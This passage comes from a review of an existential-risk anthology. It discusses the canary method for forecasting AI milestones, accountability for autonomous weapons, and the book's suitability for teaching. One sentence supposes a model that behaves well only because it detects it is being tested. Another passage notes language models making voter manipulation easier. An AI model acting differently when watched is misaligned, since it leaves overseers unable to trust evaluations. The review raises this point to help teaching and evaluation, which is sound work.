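| Moving through clutter | Recovering from mistakes without help |
| Noticing its own mistakes | Recovering from mistakes without help |
| Recovering from mistakes without help | Doing all the housework unsupervised |

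Recognising unfamiliar objects is a canary because it has three outgoing arrows, while every other milestone has one. Recovering from mistakes is a canary because every path to the finished robot runs through it. A breakthrough in recognition would give people plenty of warning, whereas a breakthrough in recovery would mean that the robot was nearly ready. If one expert persuaded the others that a robot which notices its mistakes early enough will never need to recover from them, they would add an arrow from noticing mistakes straight to the finished robot, and recovery would no longer be a bottleneck. The list of canaries therefore depends on whether the experts have drawn the arrows correctly.

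#### Voter manipulation

Cremer and Whittlestone apply the method to two events, though neither case is a full trial. One is the use of language technology to manipulate voters. They consulted no experts on this, but say they would ask managers of online political campaigns, foreign consulting firms and government bodies that run fake accounts, because these people know what limits their influence. They assume the answer would be that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot, so better language processing would make manipulation cheaper and more effective. Specialists in machine learning, child language and evolution would map the milestones. Their example of a canary is sentiment analysis, in which a program works out the emotional tone of a text.

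That canary has now appeared. Language models can judge the tone of a message and keep up a fluent conversation for as long as a voter keeps replying, so the assumed bottleneck has largely disappeared. Elections may still be hard to manipulate. Cremer and Whittlestone noted that researchers disputed how much effect earlier campaigns had had, and fluency may never have been the main obstacle if most voters ignore political messages or already know how they will vote. Interviews with campaign managers could have tested the assumption that fluency was the bottleneck, but this example leaves out that part of the method.

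#### High-level machine intelligence

The other event is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Cremer and Whittlestone define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This is a much lower bar than the definition in one survey they cite, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. Here they did have expert evidence. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what kept current machine learning from reaching HLMI. But Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows between the resulting milestones themselves, and they call the map "far from definitive". They took three candidate canaries from it:

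- Flexible representations would let a system separate the elements of what it perceives and recombine them. Cremer and Whittlestone expected this ability to support grammar, mathematical reasoning and the forming of concepts.
- Flexible memory would let a system store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. They expected it to make continual learning possible.
- Positing unobservables means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. On their map this ability leads on to reasoning about causes.

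Today's models write grammatical prose and do research-level mathematics, two of the abilities that were supposed to depend on flexible representations. Either the models have acquired such representations, and the canary has been triggered, or they gained these abilities another way, and the arrows linking the two were wrong. The chapter sets no test to distinguish these cases. Flexible memory is just as hard to measure. A model that saves notes to a file and consults them a week later stores and reuses knowledge, but the model itself has not changed. A regulator would need an agreed measurement and a pass mark for a canary, and none of the three has these.

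Cremer and Whittlestone expect maps of broad events such as HLMI to be less reliable than maps of narrow ones. They also acknowledge that a mistaken map could draw attention to the wrong research, and that even an accurate one might speed up dangerous work by showing scientists where to concentrate. But they argue that without a shared map, policymakers will rely on individual scholars' guesses, which are likely to be worse. They would also set a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they think some wasted monitoring is better than a missed warning.

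The method also assumes that enough time will pass between the warning and the event for governments to act and the public to give its views. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that some canaries may leave almost no time, and suggest that later versions estimate how long that time will be. The European exercises suggest that even a timely warning is of little use to officials who have not decided beforehand how they will respond.

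### Who answers for an autonomous weapon?

In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, American technology companies agreed to build autonomous weapons in return for government resources. Chapter 21, *It Takes a Village* (Jayanti and Avin, 2024), is about who should answer for a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) if it kills the wrong person. LAWS can select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. CSER published the original on 10 November 2020.

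The British government had told a group of experts at the United Nations that existing law and procedures were enough to govern autonomous weapons. It thought a complete ban could be counterproductive and wanted the talks to focus on human control. Jayanti and Avin tested this position by inventing a case in which a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt. They adapted the case from a published RAND war-gaming scenario and tried it out in a role-play with experts in Cambridge. They then staged a mock parliamentary inquiry, interviewing 18 specialists in fields such as military strategy, procurement, humanitarian law and robotics for 45 minutes to two hours each. They wanted to know whom to hold accountable, what information an inquiry would need, and whether the weapon's autonomy left gaps in responsibility.

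The interviews led away from the moment of the attack and back through the weapon's whole history. Jayanti and Avin identify eight stages at which people make decisions that bear on whether it is safe and lawful:

| Stage | Examples of decisions | Main parties |
|---|---|---|
| Military need | Whether the weapon is necessary; which technical approach to take | Ministry of Defence, its procurement agency, contractors |
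| Technical design | How specialised to make it; how to record its known failures | Contractors, defence scientists and analysts |
| Operator's interface | What to show the operator, what to omit, what to log | Contractors, defence scientists and analysts, operators |
| Testing | Which conditions and simulated enemies to try | Contractors, procurement agency, operators |
| Procurement | Legal review; cost against performance; training | Procurement agency, legal reviewers, contractors |
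| Deployment | What to tell commanders about its limits and record | Commanding officers, operators |
| Engagement | How to keep operators alert and hand over control | Operators |
| Feedback | How to report faults and correct them | Operators, commanding officers, procurement agency, contractors |

This is why Jayanti and Avin find the usual demand for "meaningful human control" too narrow. They think the phrase fixes attention on the final decision to strike. Suppose the rules in the Egyptian case had required an operator to approve the target, and the operator did so because the screen showed a confident identification. The designers might have left the system's uncertainty off the screen to keep it simple. Perhaps the testers never tried the weapon in a crowded street, and nobody told the commander. The strike would satisfy a rule that required only human approval, although earlier decisions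 had made that approval almost worthless.

Jayanti and Avin recommend teaching humanitarian law and ethics to everyone who works on these weapons, creating ways to report problems, and opening procedures to scrutiny. They also want governments to recognise that some design choices, such as what a machine shows its operator in wartime, are political as well as technical.

Jayanti and Avin disagree with the British government less than it first appears, because British representatives had also called for a "through-life" approach that considers human control from a weapon's development to its use. The interviews support that approach, but they also suggest that many of the people involved still think mainly about the final decision. The findings are preliminary, and Jayanti and Avin do not say how many of the 18 held each view or who was to blame for the imaginary death.

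The lack of a verdict matters because spreading responsibility across eight stages could leave each person with too little of it to punish. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) defines the accountability gap as the difficulty of holding individuals criminally responsible for war crimes when they had little or no control over the weapon. The paper replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that autonomous weapons would aim more accurately than people do, and who responds to concerns about accountability by comparing the weapons' mistakes with human ones. Making fewer mistakes would count strongly in the weapons' favour, but it would not settle who is accountable for the mistakes they still make.

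Jayanti and Avin's stages show where somebody could have prevented the death. A criminal court would still need to find an individual with the necessary intent or knowledge, and an engineer who simplified a display years earlier probably had neither. Miller (2025) addresses the wider question of collective moral responsibility in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note for an international commission that the Dutch government set up. Even where no individual is guilty of a crime, a ministry and its contractors can owe the victim's family compensation and be obliged to redesign or withdraw the weapon.

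## How the book has been received and how well it serves teaching

The mock inquiry into an autonomous weapon would make a good seminar exercise, but there is little evidence that anyone has taught from Beard and Hobson's anthology. Web searches find publisher, library and bookseller records of the book, but no independent review. The forum debate about Cremer and Kemp's paper took place in 2021, nearly three years before the book came out. Citations would also be hard to interpret, because a researcher who uses the canary method may well cite the original journal article instead of chapter 17.

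### Readers

Open Book Publishers shows on each book's home page how often people have downloaded it or read it online. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists the ten titles that readers opened most often that year. The anthology isn't among them, but it had been out for less than four months. Several of the ten are teaching texts, including *Ethics for A-Level* and a book of problems for future mathematics students, so the press can evidently reach students. Another of the ten is a guide to conservation edited by William Sutherland, who co-wrote four of the anthology's chapters.

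A year later, Open Book Publishers' *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gave a total of 3,984,028 accesses for all the press's books, without a figure for each title. Any figure for a single book would be incomplete, because many of the sites that host the books share no data and the press has been unable to track its web-page (HTML) editions since July 2023. The press also can't follow a file once someone has downloaded it, so it wouldn't count the copies that a teacher could legally give to a whole class after downloading the anthology once.

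### Courses

The book is most likely to be used in CSER's own master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. The University of Cambridge describes 24 hours of core seminars, at least four specialist modules of six hours each and eight hours on methods for studying the future, but names no set texts.

CSER's *Course Content*, an earlier description of the course, has a lot in common with the anthology. Students would take part in a group exercise about the future, learn horizon scanning and practise critically analysing popular stories about catastrophe. But CSER runs the course and its researchers wrote much of the book, so the two would probably overlap whether or not students read the book.

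The course has also moved away from "Existential Risk Studies", the editors' name for the field. One of its core modules used to be an introduction under that name, but students who start in October 2027 will instead take "Fundamentals of Global Risk and Resilience". The University of Cambridge now calls the subject "global risk studies", so it helps to search for both names when looking for related courses or readings.

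Two reading lists show what teachers and researchers recommended before the anthology existed. CSER's *Understanding Risk and Resilience* includes the paper by Avin and colleagues that became chapter 3, along with podcasts and a workshop report. Recommending the paper doesn't count as use of the book.

The other list is the University of Chicago's *Are We Doomed class syllabus* (2024), for a course on existential risk. Its readings on AI include *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, with its policy supplement, and an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The anthology has no general introduction of this kind to the dangers of AI, so a teacher who wanted one would have had good reason to keep these readings after September 2024.

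### Are these the field's key texts?

Beard and Hobson's publisher says that the anthology brings together a "diversity of key texts" in the field. The contents list gives some support for "diversity", since it names 81 authors. But 45 of them appear only in chapters 9 and 16, which have 24 and 36 authors respectively. The other 36 people wrote the remaining 21 chapters.

Kemp worked on eight of the 23 chapters, Beard on six, and Shahar Avin, Sutherland and Catherine Rhodes on four each. At least one of the first three worked on 14 chapters, and at least one of the five worked on 16, or about 70% of the book.

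The bioengineering chapter's long author list is better evidence of diversity than chapter 9's. Horizon scanning depends on getting candidate issues from people with different knowledge, so the bioengineering chapter's 36 authors probably broadened its contents. Chapter 9 has 24 authors, but it describes a tool for finding publications. A large group may have made the tool better, but the chapter does not present 24 views of existential risk.

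The contributors are a small group, but the first two chapters give quite different accounts of the field. The book includes Cremer and Kemp's long attack on the Techno-Utopian Approach. However, it has no chapter by Bostrom or Ord, and none written mainly to defend their position. Students therefore learn about that position mostly from people who reject at least part of it. Beard and Torres treat it with some sympathy, but their summary is a poor substitute for the original argument.

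The main problem with the phrase "key texts" is that the book leaves out Bostrom's 2002 paper. Beard and Torres date the unified field to that paper, and most readers would expect to find it in such a collection. A teacher who sets chapter 2 should also set Bostrom's paper, so that students can judge whether Cremer and Kemp describe their opponents fairly.

The publisher also states the narrower aim of showing the new ideas and approaches that have come from researchers in and around CSER. The book does this well, covering subjects from volcanoes near shipping routes to the duties of pension funds. A book about one research community can reasonably draw heavily on its members, but it is a mistake to describe this one as a collection of the whole field's key texts.

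### Is it the state of the art?

The publisher also claims that the book surveys the "current state of the art". This comes closest to being true for methods, and a reader could try several of the techniques in the second part after reading the relevant chapter.

The coverage of particular dangers is more selective. Beard and Hobson include a chapter on bioengineering but none mainly about pandemics, one on nuclear disarmament diplomacy but none on the effects of a nuclear war, and one on volcanoes but none on asteroids. An anthology can reasonably make such choices, but a survey of the state of the art should at least cover the dangers its field discusses most.

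The gaps are largest for a teacher of AI safety. No chapter deals mainly with any of these subjects:

- technical alignment, which is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend
- interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer
- model evaluation, which includes testing what a model can do and how it behaves
- the regulation of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

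Suppose a class has to decide whether a company should release a new model. The students would need to know how to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and what the law requires the company to report. They would also have to consider whether the model might behave well only because it detected that it was being tested, and whether researchers could find this out by examining its internal workings. Chapter 17 could help them choose which abilities to watch for, but it doesn't explain how to measure them. They could use Jayanti and Avin's approach from chapter 21 to trace responsibility back through the model's design and testing, though they would have to work out the stages themselves.

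This is partly because all three AI chapters predate ChatGPT. The editors' view of the field may be another reason. In their introduction, Beard and Hobson write that existential risk research still focuses strongly, and "arguably disproportionately", on dangers from technologies such as AI and biotechnology. The AI chapters take up about 60 of the book's 708 main pages. That is a defensible share for a book about global risk in general, especially one whose editors want to draw attention to neglected dangers, but it is too little for the main text of a course on AI safety.

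### Alternatives for teachers

The anthology's companion volume, *The Era of Global Risk*, is a better first book for most students. Rees and colleagues commissioned its 11 essays, and at 334 pages it is less than half as long as the anthology. They meant it to be accessible to students of global risk, according to CSER's announcement, *New Book* (2023). By contrast, the anthology's publisher recommends the anthology first of all to researchers and academics.

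Commissioning essays has an advantage for teaching, because editors can divide a subject among their authors and ask each to start from the beginning, whereas an anthology has to use papers written for specialists. The companion's essays cover the history of the field, theories of societal collapse, the governance of science, global justice, natural disasters and ecological breakdown. They give newcomers much of the background they need for the anthology's more specialised chapters.

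The companion also gives more space to AI. One essay, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, is a history of AI existential safety, the study of how to keep AI from causing an existential catastrophe. Another is about how military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. Together they fill about 90 of the companion's 310 main pages. But the companion came out in August 2023, so a teacher would have to add newer material on AI to it as well.

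Some chapters of the two volumes would work well as pairs. CSER's *Book Launch* describes Lara Mani's contribution to the companion as a chapter on the risk from asteroids and volcanoes. A class could read it before the anthology's chapter on smaller eruptions, which Mani co-wrote. Similarly, the companion's essay on military AI would prepare students for the narrower question of who is responsible for an autonomous weapon.

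A dedicated textbook makes more sense for a course on AI safety itself. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, opens with an overview of how AI could cause a catastrophe and then explains how machine learning works. Later chapters cover the monitoring and alignment of individual systems, safety engineering, ethics, competition between developers, and governance. Hendrycks also uses the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so students could move from his book to chapter 4 of the anthology without learning new terms. Evaluation methods and laws have changed since 2024, so a teacher would need recent readings on both.

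The anthology is most useful to master's and research students who already know the basics and want to choose a method or find a dissertation topic. Some of its chapters are also easy to turn into exercises:

- A methods class could run a small horizon scan using the steps in chapter 7. A teacher who repeated this every year could see which of the issues picked in earlier years had turned out to matter.
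- An AI safety class could draw its own map of milestones before reading chapter 17, then compare it with Cremer and Whittlestone's map and with what today's models can do. Where the maps disagree, students would have to say what evidence could show which arrows are wrong.
- Public policy students could begin with chapter 19's map of existing institutions and use it to judge the proposals for representing future generations in chapter 22.
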